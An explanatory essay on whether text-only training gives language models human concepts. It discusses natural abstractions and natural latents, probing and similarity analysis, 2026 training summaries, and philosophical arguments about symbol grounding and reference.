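# Is text-only training the same environment that shaped human concepts?

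## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued over whether a learner could form human concepts from words alone. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have taken up the same question for language models. A concept here means an internal grouping or dimension that a learner uses to sort, predict and reason about things.

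A two-year-old learning the concept "lemon" might find lemons in a kitchen bowl, see that they are yellow, feel their waxy skin, bite one, and hear from her father that it's sour. Over a few years she connects the look, weight, smell and taste with one another and with the word. A text-only model, meaning a language model trained on written text and no images, sound or sensor data, learns about lemons from recipes, botany articles, poems, shopping lists and complaints about unreliable used cars, which Americans also call lemons. Its only access to the fruit is through sentences written by people, most of whom have encountered it. Both the child and the model would say that lemons are sour, but it is much less obvious that the same concept lies behind the two answers.

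Alignment researchers care about this question because people steer AI systems with words and examples, which works only if something inside the system corresponds to what the words mean. Suppose an engineer wants a model never to deceive its user. If the model has an internal concept of deception that matches the human one, the instruction can refer to it, and the engineer can look for that concept among the model's internal numbers, monitor it or train on it. If the model's nearest concept is closer to "statements that readers later complain about", it will match deception in most ordinary cases but miss the lies nobody catches, which are the ones the engineer was worried about. Even a matching concept would not by itself make the model honest, since a system can represent a value without acting on it.

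Some theories predict that this will go well. The best known is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that a wide range of learners in the same environment will settle on the same concepts. Whether it applies to text-only models depends on what "the same environment" means, a phrase that covers several things that can vary separately.

### Five parts of an environment

A learner's environment has at least five parts: the world that causes the data, the channel through which the data arrives, what the learner is rewarded for, whether it can act, and other minds. Text-only training shares the world with human learning, and it shares other minds through a written record. It shares human rewards only indirectly. The data arrives through a different channel, and the learner cannot act.

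The world comes first because everything else depends on it. Lemons contain citric acid no matter who is learning about them, and that fact explains both the child's grimace and the wording of a lemonade recipe. Text and the world don't overlap perfectly, because people also write about dragons and tax law, and they leave out much of what they assume every reader knows.

The two learners differ most in the channel through which they learn. The child gets light, pressure, smell and taste, along with speech about whatever is in front of her. The model gets a sequence of tokens, which Anthropic's *model training notice* describes as short chunks of text, often only a few characters long. The program represents each token by its number in a fixed list, and the number for "lemon" doesn't encode the fruit's color. Writing also discards detail. Someone who writes "a lemon" leaves out that lemon's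 exact shade and the dent in it.

Reward determines which differences are worth tracking. A child has reason to tell lemons from oranges, for example, because they taste different. In text-only training, the model is rewarded only for assigning high probability to the token that actually comes next, so that difference matters to the extent that it changes the words that follow. Human priorities still affect the training signal, because people write about what matters to them, such as a sour taste.

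The child can also squeeze the lemon, drop it, or bite it again to check. People often tell a cause from a coincidence by trying things out in this way. A model learning to predict text doesn't choose which sentence it sees next, and a wrong guess doesn't change the text. But it does have other people's reports of what they tried, such as a note that warm milk curdled when someone added lemon juice.

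In one respect, a model trained only on text is exposed to more minds than any child is, because until recently people wrote nearly all the text such models learned from. But those people weren't talking to the model and didn't notice what it misunderstood. A parent follows a child's gaze, names what she is looking at, and corrects her when she calls a grapefruit a lemon.

Much of the disagreement about text-only models is about which of these parts most shapes concepts. If concepts depend mostly on the structure of the world, a learner with an unusual channel such as text should miss some detail but still form the same main categories. If they depend mostly on having a body and needs, a learner with neither should form different categories even after reading everything.

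### Three things that "same concepts" can mean

Two learners might agree on coarse structure, meaning broad categories. For example, both might group lemons with limes and oranges but not with hammers. This level of agreement is easy to reach, since a crude count of which words appear together is often enough to produce it.

They might also agree on fine structure, meaning the order of things within a category, such as whether a lemon is more like a lime or a grapefruit. A cook, a botanist and a painter could each answer that differently while agreeing about what counts as fruit. Fine structure is closer to what the engineer with the deception problem needs. Nearly any model will separate lying from an unrelated activity like gardening, but the harder question is where it places a tactful omission or a true statement chosen to mislead.

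Finally, their concepts might refer to the same things, so that "lemon" stands for the actual fruit in both heads. Concepts can refer to the same things without having the same similarity structure, and the reverse is also possible. A toddler and a greengrocer both refer to lemons, though they would arrange the fruit shelf very differently. If a novelist invented a planet with one fruit for each of ours and kept every ratio of sweetness, size and colour the same, the two sets of fruit would have exactly the same similarity structure, but a person who knew only the novel would still know nothing about lemons. Explaining how a symbol comes to stand for a thing is an old puzzle called the symbol grounding problem, and measurements of similarity can't solve it on their own.

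The distinction matters for reading the evidence because nearly every experiment in this area measures some kind of similarity. A model can do well on broad categories and poorly on fine detail, and neither result directly tests reference.

### Convergence and inheritance

Suppose a text-only model separates lemons from limes just as English speakers do. It might have worked out from scattered evidence about recipes, colours, trees and prices that there are two kinds of fruit, or it might simply have picked up that English writers use two words. Concept convergence occurs when different learners end up with concepts that can be translated into one another. The theories predict it because they hold that the world pushes every learner in the same direction. Inheritance is similarity that arises because a model copies distinctions that humans already put into text. Either could make a model's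 concepts match ours, so the match alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Concepts that a model inherits from human writing can still be useful. An engineer who wants a model to understand "deception" may not mind whether it found the idea or copied it. But the origin of the concepts affects what we can predict from the model's agreement with people. Copied distinctions cover only what people have written about, so inherited agreement gives little assurance about fields where people have not yet made the relevant distinctions, and more capable systems may well do much of their work in those fields. Inherited agreement also doesn't support the claim that an independent learner, with a different history and no access to our books, would arrive at our concepts.

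One way to tell the two apart is to look for structure that people rarely spell out and that the model would have to assemble from indirect clues. Another is to compare the text-only model with a learner whose data contained no human words, such as a network trained on unlabelled photographs. Even that network would inherit some structure from people, because people chose what to photograph.

Agreement between two language models is even weaker evidence. They have usually been trained on much of the same internet text, and some are now trained partly on data generated by other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra. It would therefore not be surprising if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 grouped things alike.

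### How researchers look for a concept inside a model

Text-only models learn from next-token prediction. Given "She squeezed a lemon over the", a model might assign probability 0.4 to "fish", 0.2 to "salad" and nearly zero to "piano". If the next word is "fish", the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, here −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the model had given "fish" 0.8, the penalty would have been about 0.22. Training adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over trillions of tokens, without anyone supplying a definition of a lemon.

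To make its prediction, the network turns each token into numbers and transforms them through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the list of numbers it computes for a piece of input at a given layer. Real hidden states usually contain thousands of numbers. If they had only three, the hidden state for "lemon" might be (0.9, −0.2, 1.1) in "the lemon was sour" and (−0.4, 1.3, 0.2) in "my car is a lemon". The numbers differ because the network also uses the surrounding words to compute them.

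A static word embedding has no such flexibility, because it gives each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers), computed from which words occur near which. "Lemon" the fruit and "lemon" the unreliable car therefore share a vector. In the simplest form, the vector is a row of counts. Suppose that in some collection of text "lemon" appears near "sour" 80 times, near "juice" 120 times and near "engine" 3 times, while "lime" has the counts 70, 110 and 1, and "piston" has 0, 1 and 90. The cosine, a standard measure of whether two vectors point in the same direction, is above 0.99 for lemon and lime and about 0.03 for lemon and piston. Practical methods compress millions of such counts into a few hundred numbers. Static embeddings make a useful baseline because they are so simple. If they already contain some piece of human knowledge, finding it in a large language model isn't evidence of anything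 more sophisticated.

To find out whether hidden states carry information about a particular property, researchers fit a linear probe, a simple linear formula that predicts a known property from the hidden state. Imagine hidden states of two numbers, a and b, and a set of human ratings of how sour various fruits are. Fitting on forty fruits might yield the formula

sourness = 2a + b − 1.

The probe is tested on fruits that weren't used to fit it. Suppose the hidden state for "lemon" is (4, 1), so the probe predicts 8, while people's average rating is 9. For lime, orange and banana, suppose the probe predicts 8, 5 and 1, and people's average ratings are 8, 4 and 1.

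R² turns these errors into a score. It is one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the true values from their average. The errors for the four fruits are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2. The true ratings average 5.5, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 41. R² is therefore 1 − 2/41, or about 0.95. A perfect probe scores 1, and a formula that always gives the average scores 0. On held-out items, the score can be negative if the probe does worse than that formula.

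When a probe has thousands of numbers per word and only a few dozen words to fit, it can fit noise perfectly, so its score on those words means very little. A high score on held-out words shows that a simple formula can read the information from the model's numbers, but not that the model uses it.

Probes need a known property to aim at. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without one. The researcher takes a set of items, lists the distance between every pair of them in one system, makes the same list for the other system, and correlates the two lists. The systems can be of entirely different kinds, say human similarity ratings and a network's hidden states, because only the distances enter the comparison. Here is an invented case with four items:

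| Pair | Distance for people | Distance in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lemon – lime | 1 | 3 |
| lime – banana | 2 | 2 |
| lemon – banana | 3 | 1 |
| lemon – hammer | 9 | 9 |
| lime – hammer | 9 | 9 |
| banana – hammer | 9 | 9 |

The correlation across all six pairs is about 0.95, but it comes entirely from the gap between the fruit and the hammer. Without the hammer, the correlation across the three remaining fruit pairs is exactly −1. People put the lemon closest to the lime, while the model puts it closest to the banana. The numbers are contrived, but the effect is real, and a single RSA score over a mixed list of items reflects coarse structure more than fine structure.

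### How developers train today's leading models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the 2026 summaries show that the leading systems learn from more than text. For GPT-6 Astra, which went on the EU market in September, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same size bands for text and images and marks audio and video as not applicable. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the Gemini 3 Pro family as trained on all four, including speech recordings and sound effects. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that family's successor in October.

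GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are multimodal, meaning that they learn from text and at least one other kind of input. But the other input gives them less direct information about the world than the totals suggest. GPT-6 Astra receives part of its audio and video data as text, in the form of transcripts, captions or metadata. Claude Opus 5's image data includes web pages with the pictures left in place among the words, so a human author has already chosen which pictures go with which text.

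Prediction is also only the first stage of training, called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, developers use human preferences and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or a series of actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists both kinds of data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's models learned through reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. Some of this training involves acting, at least on a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes computer-use environments in its review of training data. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes mixing vision and language throughout pre-training, then using reinforcement learning to train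 the model jointly on more than 30 categories of task, from perception to work as an agent.

So current training changes four of the five parts of the environment. Images widen the input channel. Scores for finished tasks replace or supplement credit for predicting the next word. Models in computer-use environments can act and observe the results, though they work with files and web pages rather than physical objects. People who rate a model's answers are responding to it, which is a limited version of what a parent does. Models still mostly lack a body. For example, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) built for reasoning about physical space and trained on additional embodied reasoning tasks, takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs text.

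Strictly text-only training is therefore now a limiting case that describes few leading products. Some language-only models still exist, and *GLM-5V-Turbo* compares its model with one, its base GLM-5-Turbo. But text-only training is mainly valuable as a research tool. A multimodal model that places lemons next to limes may have learned to do so from photographs. If a model has never received an image, whatever it has learned about how a lemon looks must have come from words.

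## When theory predicts that two learners will share concepts

Text alone could be enough for a learner to share human concepts if most of the facts people write down are ones any learner would need to track. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims that could be true or false separately.

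Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, when balls bounce around in a sealed box without losing energy, collisions magnify any small uncertainty about them until nobody can predict where a given ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, and those are all that anyone can still know about the system. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to how far the gear has turned. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use roughly these summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

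Evidence for one claim can leave the others open. In an early follow-up, summarized in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth used randomly wired networks of variables. Two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, as abstractability predicts. But people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the result had little bearing on human-compatibility.

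If all three claims hold, text looks like a promising source of shared concepts, because a sentence is usually far removed from the thing it describes. Someone who writes that a kettle is hot conveys something about its temperature but nothing about its individual molecules. But people also use concepts at much closer range. The softness of a particular lemon matters to the cook squeezing it and to almost nobody else, and it is rarely written down.

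### Natural latents

The claim that two learners will form "roughly the same summaries" is too vague to prove, so Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study a narrower case. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about some data but explain it with different latents, which are variables they never observe directly but use to account for what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

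Split the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might come from different places or times. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions. One is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

In words, once you know Λ, neither part of the data tells you anything more about the other. The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

You could therefore work out Λ from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either of two well-separated regions, and once you know that reading, measuring the molecules in one region gives you no further information about those in the other.

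Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of the error. H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₁ is known, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Approximate redundancy requires H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be small. For mediation, the error is how much information the two parts still share once Λ is known.

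The central theorem applies to any two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same data. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact version has a short proof. Hold Λ at one value. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), which you calculate from them separately, are independent as well. But both equal Λ′, so they always match. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither of them varies. (If each came out "heads" half the time, they would disagree on half of all occasions.) So fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. In the approximate version the errors add up:

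H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates between X₁ and X₂, as any latent that fully explains their link must. Because natural latents are redundant, Bob's latent determines Alice's, and someone with full access to Bob's model could in principle recover Alice's concept from it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

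Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂. For a guarantee to cover both choices, Alice must be able to compute her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This part of the proof also shows how little the theorem requires of Bob. If he keeps a verbatim copy of X₁, he has a mediator, but Alice's concept is "in" his model only in the sense that a gas's temperature is in a list of every molecule's speed. To conclude that the two concepts are equivalent, we also need Bob's latent to be natural.

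### A coin, a watcher and a reader

Wentworth and Lorell work through the case of a coin with an unknown bias. Carol initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because if she knew it, she could learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The majority side is approximately redundant, because knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem implies that any latent that mediates exactly between the batches, whether it is the bias or a latent inside a neural network, determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

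The exact bias isn't redundant, since 1,000 tosses determine it only to within a few hundredths, but a rounded version is. Coarser rounding makes the latent more redundant but a worse mediator. For example, "mostly heads" ignores the difference between a bias of 0.6 and one of 0.95, and that difference still links the two batches.

Suppose two learners are estimating how often a coin lands heads, and the true rate is 70%. One watches the tosses, and the other only reads reports of them. From 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the watcher estimates 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.015. If reporters write down every toss accurately, the reader has the same data in different symbols and reaches the same estimate. If they write down only a random tenth of the tosses, her estimate is still unbiased, at about 0.70, but its standard error rises to about 0.045 because she has less data.

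The result changes if reporters mostly mention surprises. With this coin, tails is the surprising side. Suppose they report nine in ten tails and only one in ten heads. The reader sees 270 reports of tails and 70 of heads, and if she takes them at face value she concludes that the coin lands heads about 21% of the time. She can correct for this if she knows the reporters' habits, because

odds of heads in the reports = odds of heads for the coin × (rate of reporting heads ÷ rate of reporting tails).

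Here 70/270 equals the coin's odds of heads times 1/9, so the odds are 7 to 3 and the bias is 0.70. If she doesn't know the reporting rates, she can't separate them from the bias. A fair coin would produce the same mixture of reports if the reporting rates for heads and tails were in the ratio 7 to 27. With a million more reports, she would know the mixture more exactly, but she still couldn't tell how much of it was due to the coin and how much to the reporters.

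She may still learn which side the coin favours. If she knows that reporters always mention the rarer side and never the more common one, she can infer from a page containing only "tails" that the coin favours heads. If she also knows the number of tosses, she can subtract the tails to find the number of heads and estimate the bias. Without that number, she can't distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 95% of the time.

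This is consistent with the theorem. Two batches of reports from people with the same habits have an approximate natural latent, which is the share of reports that mention heads. Either batch reveals it, and it accounts for what the batches have in common. Any competent reader should find it, so two readers would agree closely. But this share depends on both the coin and the reporters' habits, whereas the watcher's latent is about the coin alone. To separate the two, the reader needs another kind of text, such as a complete log of tosses or a plain statement that the coin favours heads.

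### When the observables differ

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same X₁ and X₂. A person and a text-only model don't meet that condition, since the model assigns no probability to the sight of a lemon. Some recent theory allows for differences between learners, but only ones smaller than the gap between seeing and reading. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), for example, represents world models as machines that turn inputs into outputs, and looks for convergence between learners with slightly different data and interfaces.

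*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes an easier case, in which Alice and Bob watch one room through cameras in opposite corners. Neither sees the other's feed, but each can work out what is in the room, so the contents of the room are the intended natural latent. If Bob had a written inventory instead of a camera, both would still know about the sofa, but Bob probably wouldn't know how the light falls on it.

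One repair is to apply the theorem only to data that both learners have. Wentworth and Lorell let Alice and Bob disagree about anything outside X, and people read too, so X can be text. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two separate bodies of writing, say cookery and botany. Suppose that a person and a model have the same expectations about both, and that the model's latent mediates between Y₁ and Y₂. If a human concept Λ is also redundantly present in the text, meaning that H(Λ | Y₁) and H(Λ | Y₂) are both small, the same proof shows that the model's latent determines Λ to within the same error. The person may have learned the concept by sight, as long as either body of text would have been enough to work it out.

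The mediation requirement is probably the easiest to meet. A model that reads Y₁ and then predicts Y₂ passes everything it uses from Y₁ through its hidden states, so together those states mediate between the two texts, at least in the model's own predictions. The redundancy requirement is harder to meet in text, and the split between concepts that meet it and those that don't doesn't quite match the split between abstract and sensory concepts.

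The sourness of lemons easily meets the theorem's condition, because readers can learn it from either cookery books or chemistry books. The exact yellow of a lemon's skin probably doesn't, because people can see it at a glance but most writers just call it "yellow". The force needed to loosen a tight jar lid also probably fails, because people learn it by hand in a few attempts but almost nobody describes it. A fact that appears in only one diary fails for a different reason. The model may well memorise it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, because a latent can link the diary to the rest of human writing without containing that fact.

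The engineer who wanted a model to understand deception has a version of the coin problem, because people write far more about detected lies than undetected ones. Novels and memoirs help, since they often describe successful lies from the liar's point of view, but a reader would still have to work out how the writers chose which lies to include.

### How much error the theory can absorb

Exact natural latents rarely exist. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for the information-theory program dit, explains why with a game. Each player sees one variable, and without communicating, they must all write down the same symbol, chosen to carry as much information as possible. If one player watches a fair coin toss and the other reads a report that is always right, both can write the result and share a full bit. If one report in a hundred is wrong at random, no informative symbol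 is certain to match, and the exactly shared information drops to zero. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this quantity to natural latents and notes that typical distributions have no exactly shared variable.

The theorem was always meant to allow for approximation. If one report in a hundred is wrong, the reader's remaining uncertainty about the toss is only about 0.08 bits, and an error of that size carries through to the theorem's conclusion. Everyday concepts need the same tolerance. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between two random sets of a thousand or more dogs. Each set gives those properties closely but not exactly.

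The theorem allows mediation and redundancy to be approximate, but not the two learners' agreement about the data. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, since that much evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the entire million-bit message, while Bob's contains nothing.

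This matters for text-only models because a person's expectations about text will at best be close to a model's. One commenter on the post thought a language model's training text and a human's experience were unlikely to differ in this way. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

The same post partly fixes this with a latent built by redrawing each part of the data at random, given the rest. This latent stays fairly stable when the predictions shift, though the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the shortest programs that reproduce the data, so predictions no longer need to match. But both minds must still compress the same data, and a reader and a perceiver have different data.

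Even a perfect guarantee would cover only information, which can be present in a form that nobody can use. A scrambled message, for example, can in principle determine the original text even if unscrambling it would take longer than the age of the universe. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) makes the general point that information theory largely leaves open how a learner organises its concepts internally. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but have not proved, that a system with limited room to pass information along will often end up representing a natural latent, because it is the smallest mediator. A successful linear probe is therefore evidence that the concept is present in a simple form, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

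### Goals, bodies and needs

No mind can keep everything, and what it should discard depends on what it wants. One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post compared this to file compression, where the best lossless method is the same for everyone but the best lossy one depends on which details you care about.

Wentworth replied that a learner's goals determine which of the available concepts it forms, but not which concepts are available. Islanders near the equator may never need the concept of snow, but he argued that if they do form one, it will be the same as everyone else's, because nothing is arbitrarily similar to snow without being snow. He pointed out that people learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the possible meanings formed a continuum. He accepted that different learners might draw slightly different boundaries, as different clustering programs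 do on the same data, but still expected them to find one of a few groupings. This argument supports agreement on broad categories better than agreement on their exact boundaries. A slight shift in the boundary of "deception" could determine whether a tactful omission counts as deception.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) formalizes the worry about goals with an agent that scores its ways of grouping situations by how well it can predict its own labels for them. A coarse grouping that merges two states requiring different actions can outscore the correct one, whatever the agent does, and the labels it generates will never reveal the mistake. A text-only model is less prone to this failure because it has to predict words that people chose. A death cap and an edible mushroom can look alike, but people write very different sentences about them. The model's distinctions then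 follow the writers' goals, and it may still miss differences that no writer cared about.

Bodies and needs raise a harder problem, since they may shape which concepts are available to learn. The commenter who brought up compression suggested that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Tools matter as well. Traditional Pacific navigators track a voyage by imagining how a third island, used as a reference, moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge, although the island is sometimes imaginary. Both groups had human brains and the same ocean, but they still found each other's concepts hard to follow. The anthropologists eventually worked it out, which fits a theorem about what can be translated in principle, but translation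 may still be slow.

Wentworth also agreed that a concept that starts out as a human peculiarity can become natural once enough people act on it, because a learner then needs it to predict what happens elsewhere. This matters a great deal for text, since courts, strikes, apologies and many novels are hard to predict without some notion of justice. A text-only model could pick up that notion without sharing any of the instincts behind it, but it would have inherited the concept from people rather than arrived at it independently.

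## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

Two learners can have much of the same information even if one learner's word "lemon" isn't about lemons. Philosophers use "grounding" for whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. The argument over whether text can provide grounding began with programs much simpler than language models.

### Harnad's dictionary

In the 1980s many AI researchers thought of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, using only the symbols' shapes. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how such symbols could mean anything to the system itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He gave the example of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because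 she knows a lot about the world and what people tend to write. Someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to another. Harnad added in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary, which extends the argument to a language model's training text.

Suppose a dictionary defines "lemon" as "a sour fruit" and "sour" as "tasting like a lemon". A reader who knows all the other words in both definitions still can't learn either word from them alone, but if she learns one some other way, she can learn the other from its definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to look for the smallest set of words in real dictionaries that a reader must already know to learn all the rest from definitions alone. This set can't be empty because dictionary definitions are circular.

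Harnad's solution was to connect the first words to the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms a copy of it, which he called an iconic representation. By comparing these copies, a person can tell two horses apart. To recognise any horse as a horse, she also needs a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things she might confuse with them, such as mules. Harnad called this a categorical representation and suggested that a neural network could learn it from examples and feedback. The name "horse" then attaches to the detector. Once the word "stripes" has a detector too, she can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra she sees.

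Harnad's zebra example shows how much a learner who already has a few grounded words can learn from language. On his account, a text-only model has no grounded words from which its other words could get their meaning. But he limited this claim to theories of the mind. If ungrounded symbols could do everything an engineer wanted, he saw no reason to require that they mean anything to the machine.

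### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into an argument about language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells their story. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands message each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Eventually it cuts the cable and uses those patterns to answer both castaways itself. It has never encountered the things above the water that the signals describe, and it may not even realise that the signals are messages.

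The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. A text-only model receives only form. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives Bender and Koller's definition of form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, pixels or bytes.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. A learner can't work out this relation from form alone.

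It follows that the model doesn't learn meaning. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. That is evidence against the prediction but not against the three premises, since an octopus might fool the castaways forever without meaning anything by its signals.

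### Meaning as a word's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the premise that meaning has to involve something outside language. They draw on conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's meaning comes from the part its concept plays in a person's reasoning. The word "and" is the easiest case, because no object in the world corresponds to it. Someone who knows that lemons are sour and that lemons are yellow will accept "lemons are sour and yellow", and will infer each half from that sentence. On this view, a person who reliably makes these inferences means *and* by "and". A text-only model can learn the same pattern, and in principle it could learn the much larger set of inferences involving "lemon".

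Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the reply fails even for "and". An AND gate is an electronic component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. It follows the same pattern as the word, but an electrical panel full of AND gates doesn't make statements. They conclude that the pattern amounts to the concept *and* only when the things it joins already state something.

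Their example works well partly because its pattern is so small that it fits almost anything with two states. A web of thousands of connected words would fit far fewer things. But even a large web would face a problem that Coelho Mollo and Millière raise, which is that there are indefinitely many networks of mutually coherent representations, and something other than coherence has to determine which one fits our world.

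### Reference inherited from earlier speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the premise that a language model receives only form. They argue that the words in its training text have a history of use, and that this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crossing the sand happen to trace it. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Now suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, yet we still take him to be talking about Peano. His word therefore refers to Peano because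 of the chain of speakers and writers through which the name reached him, not because of what he believes. Philosophers call the general view externalism, because it holds that things outside the speaker's head fix reference.

Ordinary nouns can also refer to things the speaker can't identify. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. We judge that he has said something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. He relies on other people to know the difference.

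Externalism makes reference easy, but only for members of a linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model counts as one. To weaken the intuition that it can't, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the world. If Izzy came to write messages as other people do, most of us would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy is human, and we assume that he wants to get out when he writes "Get me out of here!"

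Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main objection is about intentions. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark hasn't referred to the emperor. The intention needn't be conscious, but they argue that models lack even an implicit one, because training teaches them only which tokens go together. They add that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but not of the hidden states in later layers. It is harder to say whether anything in a model amounts to an implicit intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children.

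Bender and Koller could accept much of this. They addressed whether a model can learn what words refer to, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words do refer. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke has learned almost nothing about him.

In his 2023 lecture "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?", David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think, so a model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't. His claim doesn't imply that such a being could have every thought we have. It might be able to do number theory, for example, without knowing what sour things taste like.

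### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding" itself, which researchers use for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "lemon" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The word and actual lemons |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The word and a memory of the taste |
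| Relational | A representation and other representations | The word and "citrus" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they say | A buyer and a seller making sure they both mean the fruit |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of knowledge | The word and a database of fruit |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects representations to things in the world, answers Harnad's question of how symbols get their meaning. The other kinds connect representations to more representations. This objection applies to Harnad's own solution too. If the word "horse" gets its meaning from an internal image of a horse, we still need to know what makes that image about horses.

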